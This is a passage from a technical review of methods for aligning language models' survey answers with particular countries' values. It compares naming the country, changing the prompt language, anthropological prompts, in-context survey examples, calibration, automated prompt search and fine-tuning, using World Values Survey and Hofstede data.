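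### Naming the country

The standard test of cultural prompting comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The version published in 2024 covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers used the ten survey items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, and the other two are indices of post-materialism and personal autonomy. The researchers placed 107 countries and territories on the map using survey data from 2005 to 2022.

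To find the default position, the researchers gave each model the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For cultural prompting, they changed the opening to "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]" and kept the rest. They repeated both versions in ten wordings, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen". They set the temperature to zero and averaged the resulting map positions. Every prompt was in English, so the study can't show whether the method works in other languages.

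| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (one wording only) | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's mean distance by about a third. The remaining 1.57 units is roughly the distance on the map between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. GPT-3 improved for four countries in five, but its mean distance hardly fell, whereas GPT-4o improved for fewer countries but by much larger amounts.

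The results for individual countries are even more uneven. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, which is close to a perfect correction. For 29% of countries and territories, naming the country gave no improvement or made the fit worse. Tao and colleagues list the five largest increases:

| Country or territory | Distance, no country | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
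| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

### What might explain the failures

Tao and colleagues report these failures without explaining them, so any explanation is speculative. Part of the pattern may follow from how close GPT-4o's default position already was to Finland's. The two were only 0.20 units apart, so any move of more than 0.40 units had to make the fit worse. But when the prompt named Finland, the model ended up 2.43 units away, so it must have moved at least 2.23 units. The small starting distance doesn't explain why it moved that far.

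GPT-4o may be exaggerating whatever distinguishes Finns from other people. Other models do produce caricatures. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer as a Dutch person and describe an ideal job, and it described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1 began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

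The survey format may add to the exaggeration. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another think that most people can be trusted, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model answering as the average person has to choose yes or no. If it always gives the majority answer, it will say yes every time for the first country and no every time for the second, a gap of 100 points. At a temperature of zero, there is no random variation between samples to narrow this gap, although averaging over ten wordings might help a little.

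Taiwan is a different case, because GPT-4o's default was already 2.40 units away and had room to improve. We can't tell from the distances alone whether the model moved in the wrong direction or overshot. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton thesis, separates these possibilities by measuring direction as well as distance for eight models and eight countries. Naming a country often reduced the distance, but the effect varied widely across countries and models, and a shorter distance did not always mean the model had moved in the right direction.

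Distance and direction can give different results. Suppose a model's default is at (0, 0) on the map and the target country is at (3, 0). Moving to (1, 2) reduces the distance from 3 to 2.83, even though most of the movement is along the wrong axis. Moving to (7, 0) is in exactly the right direction but increases the distance to 4. Toning down the instruction might fix the overshoot, but a model that moves along the wrong axis probably represents the country inaccurately and needs a different remedy.

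Until someone explains the failures, the safest course is to measure how well a model's default answers match each target country before adding an instruction. On these ten questions, GPT-4o matched Finland better when the prompt did not name the country.

### Comparing the two methods across eleven countries

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared language and country directly, with 63 survey items, ten models and eleven pairs of a country and a language. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of the items, 39 came from the WVS and 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. Fluent first-language speakers checked and corrected the translations. Each question went to each model in four forms:

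- in the local language, with no viewpoint specified
- in the local language, from the perspective of "a human"
- in the local language, from the perspective of, for example, "an American person"
- in English, from the perspective of the same named nationality

The researchers ran every combination 12 times, at two temperatures and with two system prompts, and collected 332,640 responses.

The main analysis excludes prompts that specified no viewpoint, because the models switched between answering as people and answering as software. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure time. Most earlier studies used prompts of this kind, so some of the drift they found may be a change in whose viewpoint the model answered from.

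Specifying a viewpoint also made the models more likely to answer. The average share of usable answers rose from 89.7% with no viewpoint to 92.7% for "a human", 95.0% for a nationality in the local language and 96.6% for a nationality in English. The share varied widely between languages. With the "human" instruction, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 92% of the time in Japanese but only 36% in Persian.

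Changing the prompt language moved the answers about as much as naming a country did, but the resulting scores matched the countries' real scores less closely. For each Hofstede dimension, *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports the correlation between each model's scores for the eleven countries and the countries' real scores. The table gives the average correlation over the ten models for four of the dimensions.

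| Dimension | Local language, "a human" | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Motivation towards achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Changing the language alone barely helped on three of these four dimensions. Naming the country helped on all four, and more in English than in the local language. On a fifth dimension, uncertainty avoidance, adding the country to a local-language prompt made almost no difference (0.19 without it and 0.18 with it). These figures are rough, since a correlation over eleven countries has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant for a single model. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude from both questionnaires that naming the country improves the fit with survey data more than matching the language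 does, and that doing both is no better than naming the country in English.

As one explanation for the advantage of English, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite Kharchenko and colleagues' suggestion that models store much of what they know about other cultures in English. A model could then use that knowledge most easily when prompted in English, but it would describe Egypt or Japan largely as outsiders see them.

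Neither method overcame the models' defaults. Under every kind of prompt, all ten models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on social tolerance. On homosexuality, their answers varied much less between countries than people's did. The standard deviation between countries, as a share of the mean, was 0.59 for human respondents. For the models, it was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the country.

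### Evidence in favour of matching the language

By contrast, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report that matching the prompt language to the survey language steers models towards a country's opinions more effectively than existing methods. They gave eight models 144 WVS questions and asked each model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The comparison covered ten countries and eight languages, and included only countries where the WVS had interviewed everyone in a single language.

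The score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's distribution and the population's, divided by the length of the answer scale. A model can score high without matching the population closely. If a population splits 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.833. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 therefore matter more than they appear to. The next table shows the results for China and Germany, with GPT-5 listed separately because it is the newest model in the test.

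| Prompt | China, all models | Germany, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.8124 | 0.8408 | 0.8348 | 0.8826 |
| Local language, no country | 0.8365 | 0.8608 | 0.8601 | 0.8801 |
| English, country named | 0.8357 | 0.8607 | 0.8953 | 0.9129 |
| Local language, country named | 0.8593 | 0.8771 | 0.8979 | 0.9130 |

On average, changing the language gained almost exactly as much as naming the country, and doing both gained nearly twice as much as either alone. These figures support the claim that switching to the local language improves a prompt whether or not it already names the country, but not that language is the better method. Liu and colleagues report that the switch was effective in over 82% of 240 cases, each with one model, one country and one of three starting prompts.

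For GPT-5, however, naming the country helped more than switching the language. Naming China improved its score by 0.061, compared with 0.025 for switching to Chinese. Naming Germany improved it by 0.030, while switching to German slightly lowered it. Once the prompt named the country, also switching the language added less than 0.003 in either case. For this model, Liu and colleagues' own data agree with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté.

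### Why the two studies disagree

Earlier studies also disagreed. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT generally matched a population better when prompted in that population's language, while researchers at Anthropic found no consistent improvement from prompting in Russian, Turkish or Chinese. Several differences in method could produce such conflicting results.

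The metrics measure different things. A correlation across countries measures whether the model orders and spaces countries correctly, and it is unaffected by any error that all countries share. Suppose three populations average 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point question. A model that answers 6, 7 and 8 has a perfect correlation, although each answer is off by four points. A model that answers 3 for everyone is off by 0.67 on average, but it has no correlation because its answers never vary. The second model would do better on Liu and colleagues' score. Their results could therefore arise if Chinese prompts made GPT-4's estimates more realistic for people in general, without making them specifically Chinese. Checking this would require comparing the model's answers to Chinese prompts with the German population's answers as well as the Chinese population's.

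The choice of questions has the same effect. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté deliberately included ten questions on ethical norms where countries differ greatly, and they excluded questions with little variation from their correlations. Liu and colleagues averaged over all 144 opinion questions. On questions where countries largely agree, a model can improve its score without learning anything about a particular country.

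The baselines also differ. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's language-only prompt asked for the perspective of "a human", which may have encouraged the models to give a universal answer, weakening the effect of language. Liu and colleagues gave no such instruction. They also asked for percentages, while Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked for a single number. Percentages can show disagreement within a country.

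The studies cover different languages and models. Liu and colleagues used Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also included Arabic, Hindi, Persian and Turkish, and LLaMA-2-Chat's results in Arabic suggest that switching languages can do harm when a model is weak in that language. Their newest models date from 2024, so the comparison with GPT-5 is based on one study and two countries.

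Official translations of a survey question don't always have the same meaning, which complicates the claim that a prompt's language carries culture. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the WVS item on "having casual sex" refers in German to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in Arabic to sex outside a formal marital relationship. A model that reads the Arabic version may match Egyptians better partly because it is answering the question that Arabic-speaking respondents heard. The gain in survey fit is real, but it would disappear when an ordinary user asks about casual sex in their own words.

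For recent models, naming the country looks like a better starting point than changing the prompt language. It did better in the study with the wider range of languages, and for the newest model in the other study. It can also distinguish between countries that share a language, which changing the prompt language cannot do. Doing both is worth testing on older or smaller models, where adding the language change sometimes doubles the improvement.

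### Whether naming a country removes drift

The direct test of whether cultural prompting controls drift is to keep the named country fixed and change only the prompt language, because a better fit to survey data doesn't show that drift has gone. If cultural prompting works, answers should differ less between languages than they do when the prompt names no country. Answers for different countries must also still differ, because a model that gave the same answer for every country in every language would have no drift either.

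The published figures allow only a partial version of this test, and the results are discouraging for most models. In Liu and colleagues' data, fit to the Chinese population differed between English and Chinese prompts by an average of 0.0241 when no country was named and 0.0236 when China was. For Germany, the difference fell only from 0.0200 to 0.0164. Naming the country raised the scores in both languages but left most of the gap between them. GPT-5 was the exception, and its gap for China fell from 0.0253 to 0.0026.

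Even GPT-5's result falls short of proving that its answers agree. Two answers can be equally far from a population on opposite sides of it. Write W for the distance that Liu and colleagues use, E and C for GPT-5's answers about China in English and Chinese, and H for the answers of the Chinese population. The triangle inequality then gives:

W(E, C) ≤ W(E, H) + W(C, H) = (1 − 0.8953) + (1 − 0.8979) = 0.207

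The two sets of answers could therefore differ by up to 21% of the scale on average and still produce the same scores. The true difference is probably much smaller, but only comparing the answers directly would show how large it is.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's results also suggest that language still influences the answers when a prompt names the country. Answers varied more between countries when the prompts were in the local languages than when they were in English, which wouldn't happen if the country's name alone determined the answer. On the Hofstede questions, the average standard deviation, as a share of the mean, was 0.15 in English and 0.24 in the local languages. The difference was larger for a WVS question about how important it is to know about science in daily life, with 0.17 in English and 0.46 in the local languages, compared with 0.22 for human respondents. Translation may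 account for some of the extra variation.

A developer who wants consistent answers across languages could translate each question into English, name the country in the English prompt, and translate the reply back. The user's language would then influence the answer only through translation errors. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that English prompts fit survey data at least as well as prompts in other languages, which makes this approach more attractive. None of these studies tested such a system, and it would lose anything in the question that translates badly.

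### How to mention the country, and what to do when nobody does

How a prompt mentions a country matters as much as whether it mentions one. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways of doing so: saying where the user comes from, telling the model to play a person from that country, and asking it to predict how people there would answer. It tests them against a baseline that relies on language alone, using 101 questions based on the World Values Survey (WVS), 13 language-country pairs, and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

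For three of the four models, asking for a prediction moved the answers toward the population's more than the other prompts did. Role-play and information about the user had weaker or less stable effects, and some of the shifts were away from the population's answers. The gains were concentrated in questions about religion, gender roles and material values related to work. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. The 21,008 responses amount to one per question in each condition, so differences on individual questions may be noise, but the overall ranking of the prompts is based on many answers.

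This result complicates drift control. A prediction is appropriate when a user asks what Egyptians think, but it is a strange answer to an Egyptian who asks for advice. The version closest to the advice case, where the model is told the user's country and replies in its own voice, was among the weaker ones.

When a user doesn't mention a country, the only clues to it are indirect, such as names and the language of the prompt. Rajesh tested whether names could replace an explicit instruction. Names influenced the answers, but less reliably than stating the country did, and the effects of the two kinds of cue were unrelated. A system that guesses a user's country from a name would therefore add a second source of unexplained variation, and it might also guess wrong.

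Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, also find that models often give English-centred answers even when they write in another language, and that adding explicit cultural context makes the answers significantly more local. They call this difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. It suggests that the models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it when the language is the only hint. Asking users for their country, or letting them set it once, should therefore work better than inferring it.

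Any cue is worth testing against a placebo, an irrelevant detail such as a house number added to the prompt. If the placebo changes the answers as much as naming a country does, the country's apparent effect may be no more than sensitivity to extra words. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Mukherjee and colleagues tested four models in 2024 and found that only GPT-4 varied as expected across different cues.

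### What the studies measured about task quality

None of the main comparisons measured whether naming a country or changing the language affects knowledge, reasoning or the quality of longer writing. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict everyday behaviour, and they call for tests on longer texts and more complex tasks. Liu and colleagues' checks covered only survey answers. They tested whether models contradicted themselves on ten related questions, and whether the results held after changes to the order of the options and the examples.

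Rigouts Terryn and Bulté recorded how often the models answered in a usable form and how consistent the answers were. Naming the country did not lower either measure. The average share of repeated answers that matched the most common one was 87.5% for English prompts that named a nationality and 87.6% for local-language prompts that said "a human". They also noticed that some models replied in English to questions in another language, which a user would see as a fault even if the numerical answer was correct.

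Changing the prompt language probably has more serious side effects than naming a country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite evidence that GPT-3.5 performed worse outside English even on tasks where the language should not matter, and Liu and colleagues note that the best language for benchmark scores may not be the best one for matching opinions. These problems matter mainly when the developer chooses the language, as in a system that translates questions before answering them. Naming a country adds only a sentence to the prompt, but if that sentence stays in the system prompt, it will also be present when the user asks for help with code or a medical question. A caricature like the Dutch cycling guide could do damage in those answers that a values survey would not measure.

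## Prompting with anthropological reasoning or example survey answers

A prompt that only names Egypt leaves the model to infer how an Egyptian would answer. Three methods give it more guidance. Anthropological prompting adds instructions for reasoning about the respondent, in-context examples add real survey answers from the country, and prompt optimisation uses a search program to find a better instruction than a hand-written one. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on how closely the model's answers match survey data, so there is very little evidence on whether they reduce drift.

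### What the anthropological prompt contains

AlKhamissi and colleagues modelled their prompt on long-term fieldwork, in which an anthropologist gets to know a group of people well enough to see things as they do. It opens with seven points, in under 200 words:

- **Emic and etic perspectives:** insiders and outsiders think about a question differently.
- **Cultural context:** answers depend on where people come from, where they live, what language they speak and who their relatives are.
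- **Individual values and personal experience:** both shape how someone understands daily life.
- **Socioeconomic background:** income, family wealth and class also affect answers.
- **Cultural relativism:** no culture is better than another.
- **Space and time:** age and place matter.
- **Nuance:** people respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

The prompt then describes a respondent, such as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum who has completed higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The model has to write one paragraph of reasoning based on the seven points before it picks an option. The study's plain prompt describes the same person but tells the model to give only the number of its answer.

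None of the seven points contains information about Egypt, so any improvement must come from knowledge the model already had but wasn't using.

### The 2024 test

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the prompt on GPT-3.5, in English, against the Egyptian respondents. The soft score, which gives credit for near misses, rose from 0.4834 to 0.5102, and the hard score, which counts only exact matches, rose from 0.2443 to 0.2838. Switching the plain prompt from English to Arabic raised GPT-3.5's scores slightly more, by 3.1 points on the soft score and 5.1 on the hard score. The fit also became more even across social classes and levels of education, but the result for people with a lower education is based on only seven of the 303 respondents.

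The new prompt added both the seven anthropological points and a chance to reason, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the points contributed anything. A third prompt that asked only for a paragraph of reasoning would have separated the two effects.

The test also used only one wording of each of the 30 questions. A four-point gain in the hard score could come from a 40-point gain on three questions and no change on the rest, and rewording those three might eliminate the overall gain.

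In AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison, majority voting may well have lowered the plain prompt's score and made the anthropological prompt look better than it was. They took the most common of five sampled answers for the plain prompt but a single answer for the anthropological prompt, and they argue that this favoured the plain prompt. But voting only helps when the model usually gives the respondent's answer, and GPT-3.5 did so in about a quarter of cases. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of five samples raises the average score of a model that is right 70% of the time from 0.70 to 0.84, but lowers the score of one that is right 30% of the time from 0.30 to 0.16.

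### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published replication on models from 2025 or 2026 that compares the anthropological prompt with a plain description of the same person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several prompts on recent models but did not include the anthropological one.

The closest thing to a replication is *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025). It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, asking them to answer as respondents in Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. Every version of the test used the anthropological prompt, so the results can't show whether it helped. The respondent was always a married, middle-class man under 50 with a higher education, a profile Kabir and colleagues chose to give the models their best chance.

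In their tests, reversing the order of the options lowered GPT-4o's soft score for Bangladesh from 85.00 to 61.89, while its score for Germany barely moved. That 23-point drop is far larger than the 2.7 points that AlKhamissi and colleagues gained from the prompt in 2024, although a soft score based on ten questions can change by ten points if one answer moves from one end of its scale to the other.

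Kabir and colleagues also described the same German respondent in both English and German, which provides a rough test of drift. The soft scores differed between the two languages by 6 to 16 points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.44 in English and 73.33 in German, while Mistral Large 2 scored 55.56 in English and 64.44 in German. So the anthropological prompt doesn't appear to remove drift, though ten questions are too few to rule out noise. The Bengali results don't help settle this because, for all five models, three of the four Bengali scores are identical to English scores for a different question format, which looks like a copying error.

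Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to bring smaller models' answers closer to survey data, but not those of larger models. If the same is true of anthropological reasoning, the gain with GPT-3.5 may not carry over to current models.

Adding personal detail without any reasoning has also had mixed results. *Examining the Expression of Human Values in Persona-assigned Prompting in LLMs* (Hillenaar, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 twelve personas for each of six countries, varying their occupation, living situation and gender. The personas sometimes brought the answers closer to the survey but more often reinforced stereotypes. This is a bachelor's thesis with ten questions, so it is weak evidence against the assumption that a more detailed description gives a better fit.

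### Putting survey answers in the prompt

Another approach is to show the model how people in the country answered similar questions. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, did this in four steps:

1. Take 237 WVS questions that other researchers had rewritten as sentences with a gap and two possible answers, such as "Religion is _ to me", with "important" and "unimportant".
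2. Measure how many short sequences of letters and words the test question shares with each of the others, using a metric called chrF++.
3. Pick five similar questions and fill each gap with the majority answer from the target country.
4. Place these five sentences above the test question, in the same language.

For example, one prompt contained sentences expressing no confidence in the press, the banks and parliament, and complete confidence in the courts and the police, followed by a question about confidence in the government. The model, Llama3-8B, answered that it had no confidence in the government. It explained that the speaker seemed to trust the judicial and law enforcement branches but not the executive.

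To test the method, Choenni and Shutova first asked each question ten times without examples. They classed a question as misaligned if any answer differed from the country's majority answer. They then repeated the misaligned questions with examples and counted how often the share of matching answers rose. With American answers and English prompts, Llama3-8B had 117 misaligned questions and improved on 73% of them. Shuffling the five examples gave the same figure, but choosing them at random worked less well, so their content matters.

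The next table gives the results by language for the three models the researchers tested most widely. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of misaligned questions that improved and the second is the percentage that got worse. A dash means they did not test the model in that language.

| Language and country | CommandR | Gemini 1.5 Pro | BLOOMz |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 65 / 8 | 70 / 14 | 51 / 31 |
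| German, Germany | 68 / 5 | 72 / 13 | 60 / 31 |
| Romanian, Romania | 70 / 11 | 66 / 15 | 63 / 28 |
| Greek, Greece | 65 / 6 | 62 / 18 | 69 / 24 |
| Turkish, Turkey | 62 / 5 | 57 / 23 | 68 / 24 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 72 / 6 | 65 / 16 | 59 / 32 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 59 / 11 | 58 / 17 | 51 / 39 |
| Korean, South Korea | 59 / 7 | 63 / 13 | – |
| Persian, Iran | 65 / 9 | – | – |
| Serbian, Serbia | – | 67 / 15 | 55 / 32 |
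| Bengali, Bangladesh | – | 53 / 24 | 53 / 36 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | – | – | 49 / 36 |
| Malay, Malaysia | – | – | 56 / 32 |
| Tagalog, Philippines | – | – | 65 / 25 |

The researchers tested Llama3-8B and Mistral 7B only in English, German and Romanian, and the models improved on 59% to 76% of misaligned questions. Mistral's results in Romanian were the weakest, and its answers got worse on a third of the questions.

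These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers selected questions on which the model had just done badly. Suppose a model gives the majority answer 90% of the time. It has a 65% chance of missing at least once in ten tries, in which case the question counts as misaligned. If the researchers asked it ten more times without examples, the score would rise in 53% of those cases and fall in 18%. The bias disappears when a model gets a question wrong every time, because chance alone would not then raise its score. CommandR's errors were mostly of this kind, which makes its results the most convincing in the table.

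Choenni and Shutova also didn't report how the examples affected questions that the model already answered correctly, which for Llama3-8B in English were about half of the 237. A developer can't know in advance which questions users will ask or which the model will get wrong, so the examples would have to be added to every question. This would presumably change some of the correct answers too. In a few cases, the only reason the model gave for agreeing with a statement was that the example answers agreed with their statements.

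Choenni and Shutova acknowledge that their target is crude. They score the model against a country's majority answer, so even when a question splits the country 55 to 45, the model scores best by giving the majority answer every time.

The study also does not show whether examples can make a model's expressed values consistent across languages, because each language came with examples from a different country. Successful examples would make the model's answers differ between languages wherever the countries disagree. A developer who wants consistency could translate one set of examples into every language. This would hold the evidence about the target population constant while the prompt language changes, but the approach is untested.

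### Personas built from survey answers

A country's majority answers to five survey questions may form a combination that no single person holds. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead use survey data to describe individuals. They argue that traits such as age or personality are only indirect proxies for the values behind an answer, so they turn survey responses on core cultural dimensions into short written profiles. They then sample profiles from the target population and combine the model's answers across them.

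In principle, this can reproduce disagreement within a country. If 60% of the sampled profiles describe religious people, about 60% of the answers should sound religious. The method requires one model call for each profile. It also requires the answers of individual respondents, whereas self-alignment requires only the majority answer to each question.

### Correcting the distribution after the model has answered

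Kambhatla and colleagues adjust the model's answers afterwards instead of changing the prompt. They obtain a distribution over the answer options, either by asking the model for percentages or by collecting five single answers. They then fit a regression that predicts each option's share among human respondents from its share in the model's answers.

Suppose the model gives four options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while people gave them 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each option provides one training pair, such as the model's 60% and the human 25% for the first option. The regression learns from many such pairs, corrects the model's shares on new questions, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One limitation is that the regression has to give the second and third options the same corrected share, because the model gave both 20%, although people chose the second five times as often as the third.

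The researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, including the WVS. They scored the fit from 0 to 100 using the distance between the two distributions. Adding demographic information to the prompt made no consistent difference, but calibration improved the fit in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points. One to ten example distributions were usually enough to train the regression.

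Much of this gain came from correcting for poor ways of collecting the answers. For the five main models with no demographic information in the prompt, calibration raised the average score from 64.0 to 84.6 when the researchers sampled single answers five times, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 when they asked for percentages. Asking for percentages therefore achieved most of the improvement without any survey data.

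The WVS results raise a more serious doubt. Nine of the 15 combinations of model and collection method without demographic information scored exactly 80.3 after calibration, up from scores between 46.5 and 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression returned the same value for every option, whatever the model's output. Rescaling equal values produces an even split, which scores fairly well on this measure. The test set also had only about four WVS questions.

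The results by region fit this explanation. With percentages, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Calibration seems to correct exaggeration, but it adds little knowledge about any particular population. Because it changes only a table of percentages, it can improve a simulated survey but not a chatbot's advice.

### Searching for a better instruction

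People usually write cultural prompts by hand and try a few wordings. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) automated the search with DSPy, a framework that treats the text of a prompt as an adjustable part of a program. They used the same ten questions and map as Tao and colleagues, with five open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Their hand-written baseline was "You are a citizen of X."

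One model, the proposer, writes candidate instructions. The target model then answers the ten questions for each country under each candidate, and the program measures how far its answers land from that country's position on the map. If d(c, θ) is the distance for country c under instruction θ, and there are n countries in the training set, the search looks for:

θ* = the instruction that minimises (1/n) Σ d(c, θ)

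Eren and colleagues compared two programs that search for better instructions. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the best instruction so far. MIPROv2 tries a wider variety of instructions, can add worked examples, and uses earlier scores to decide which combination to try next. They ran each program with a small model proposing the instructions (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters) and with a large one (GPT-OSS with 120 billion). They searched on 80% of the countries and tested the winning instruction on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times with a different group held out each time.

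MIPROv2 with the large proposer did best, beating the hand-written prompt on all five models except Llama 3.3. Llama 4 improved under every combination of program and proposer, but Gemma 3 and the GPT-OSS models improved consistently only with the best combination. Some instructions reduced the average distance but increased the distance for particular countries, as the hand-written prompts of Tao and colleagues had.

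Compared with a prompt that names no country, the optimised prompt reduced the larger GPT-OSS model's distance to Jordan by 4.289 units and to the United States by 0.142. Tao and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's distance to Jordan by 3.74 units just by naming the country in the prompt, so the optimisation may account for only a small part of the gain.

Holding out countries prevents an instruction from succeeding just by encoding the positions of the countries used in the search, but the ten questions stayed the same. By default, all five models sit towards the self-expression end of the map, away from most countries. An instruction that made every answer somewhat more cautious and conventional would therefore reduce the average distance, even for held-out countries, without improving the model's knowledge of them.

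Errors on the ten questions can also cancel out on the map, so a model that is too liberal about homosexuality and too conservative about abortion may look accurate. A stricter test would hold out questions as well as countries, by searching on these ten and checking the fit on other parts of the WVS.

Every prompt was in English, so the study has no results on drift, but the method could target it directly. A developer could ask the questions in two languages and minimise the average of:

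d(c, θ) + λ × g(c, θ)

Here d is the distance to the country averaged over the two languages, g is the distance between the model's own positions in those languages, and λ sets how much consistency matters relative to fit. A large λ would favour instructions that produce the same answers in both languages, even if they fit the country less well. Eren and colleagues recommend multilingual tests as future work.

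### What the richer methods cost

| Method | Added to each prompt | Extra computation | Survey data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropological prompting | Under 200 words, plus a description of the respondent | A paragraph of reasoning before every answer | None, except for testing |
| Example answers | Five completed questions | A similarity search for every question | Majority answers from the target country |
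| Personas from survey answers | A written profile | One model call per profile | Answers of individual respondents |
| Calibration | Nothing | Several samples per question and a small regression | Answer distributions for a few questions |
| Optimised prompts | An instruction, sometimes with examples | A search for each model | Map positions for many countries |

The search takes many model calls but happens only once per model. With 80 training countries, ten questions and one wording, fully evaluating each candidate prompt takes 800 calls. MIPROv2 reduces the number of calls by testing candidates on small batches first. Anthropological prompting needs no preparation, but the model has to generate a paragraph of reasoning for every answer. A chatbot would also have to hide that paragraph or show users its speculation about how their class and region shape their opinions.

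The model is most likely to stereotype when it speculates this way. It has to explain a person's answer by their background, and if it has little information about Fayoum, it will probably fall back on clichés about Egyptians. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that grouping people by demographics risks treating those traits as the essence of who they are. Survey examples ground the model's answers in real responses from people in the country, but only for questions that resemble ones in the survey.

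None of these studies measured how well models performed tasks other than answering survey questions. The best indication that personas can worsen performance on other tasks comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose results Hillenaar reviews. Gupta and colleagues assigned nineteen personas to models across 24 reasoning tasks, and the models often performed worse or refused to answer when playing someone from a marginalised group, such as a disabled person. A developer who uses detailed personas should therefore apply them only when a user asks about values, and will need a reliable way to recognise such questions in every language.

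## Fine-tuning on text from one language or culture

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. If the model's training data includes too little text from a country to reflect what people there think, a developer can train it on more. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* offers indirect support for this approach. In that study, two GPT-4 models answered 94 World Values Survey questions as citizens of various countries, in 21 local languages. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. The share of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance and 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's.

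This is only a correlation. Languages with few websites tend to be spoken in poorer and more religious countries, whose values are also far from the models' defaults. Fine-tuning tests the idea more directly, because the starting model stays the same and only the added text varies.

### Choices before training

Developers can use three kinds of training data:

- General text in the language, such as news or encyclopedia articles, is the easiest to collect. It contains no target for the model's values, so any change in them is a side effect.
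- Survey answers can become training examples that pair a question and a country with the answers people there gave. The target is exact, but it covers only what the survey asked.
- Simulated conversations, in which a model plays people from the culture, resemble ordinary chatbot use. They also pass on whatever that model gets wrong about the culture.

A developer also has to decide how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model replaces it with:

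W + s × BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Because r is small, B and A hold far fewer numbers than W. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 4, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 32,768, about 0.2% as many. The developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back, or store a separate adapter for each culture.

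A system with separate adapters needs a rule for choosing which one to load, and choosing by prompt language would make the expressed values change with the language. The alternative is to train one shared model on examples that name the country, so that its answers can follow the stated country instead of the language.

### Arabic training and the loss of fit to Americans

In an early example, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested two 2023 models, LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat trained further in Arabic and English. The table gives their scores, in percent, for prompts in each population's own language.

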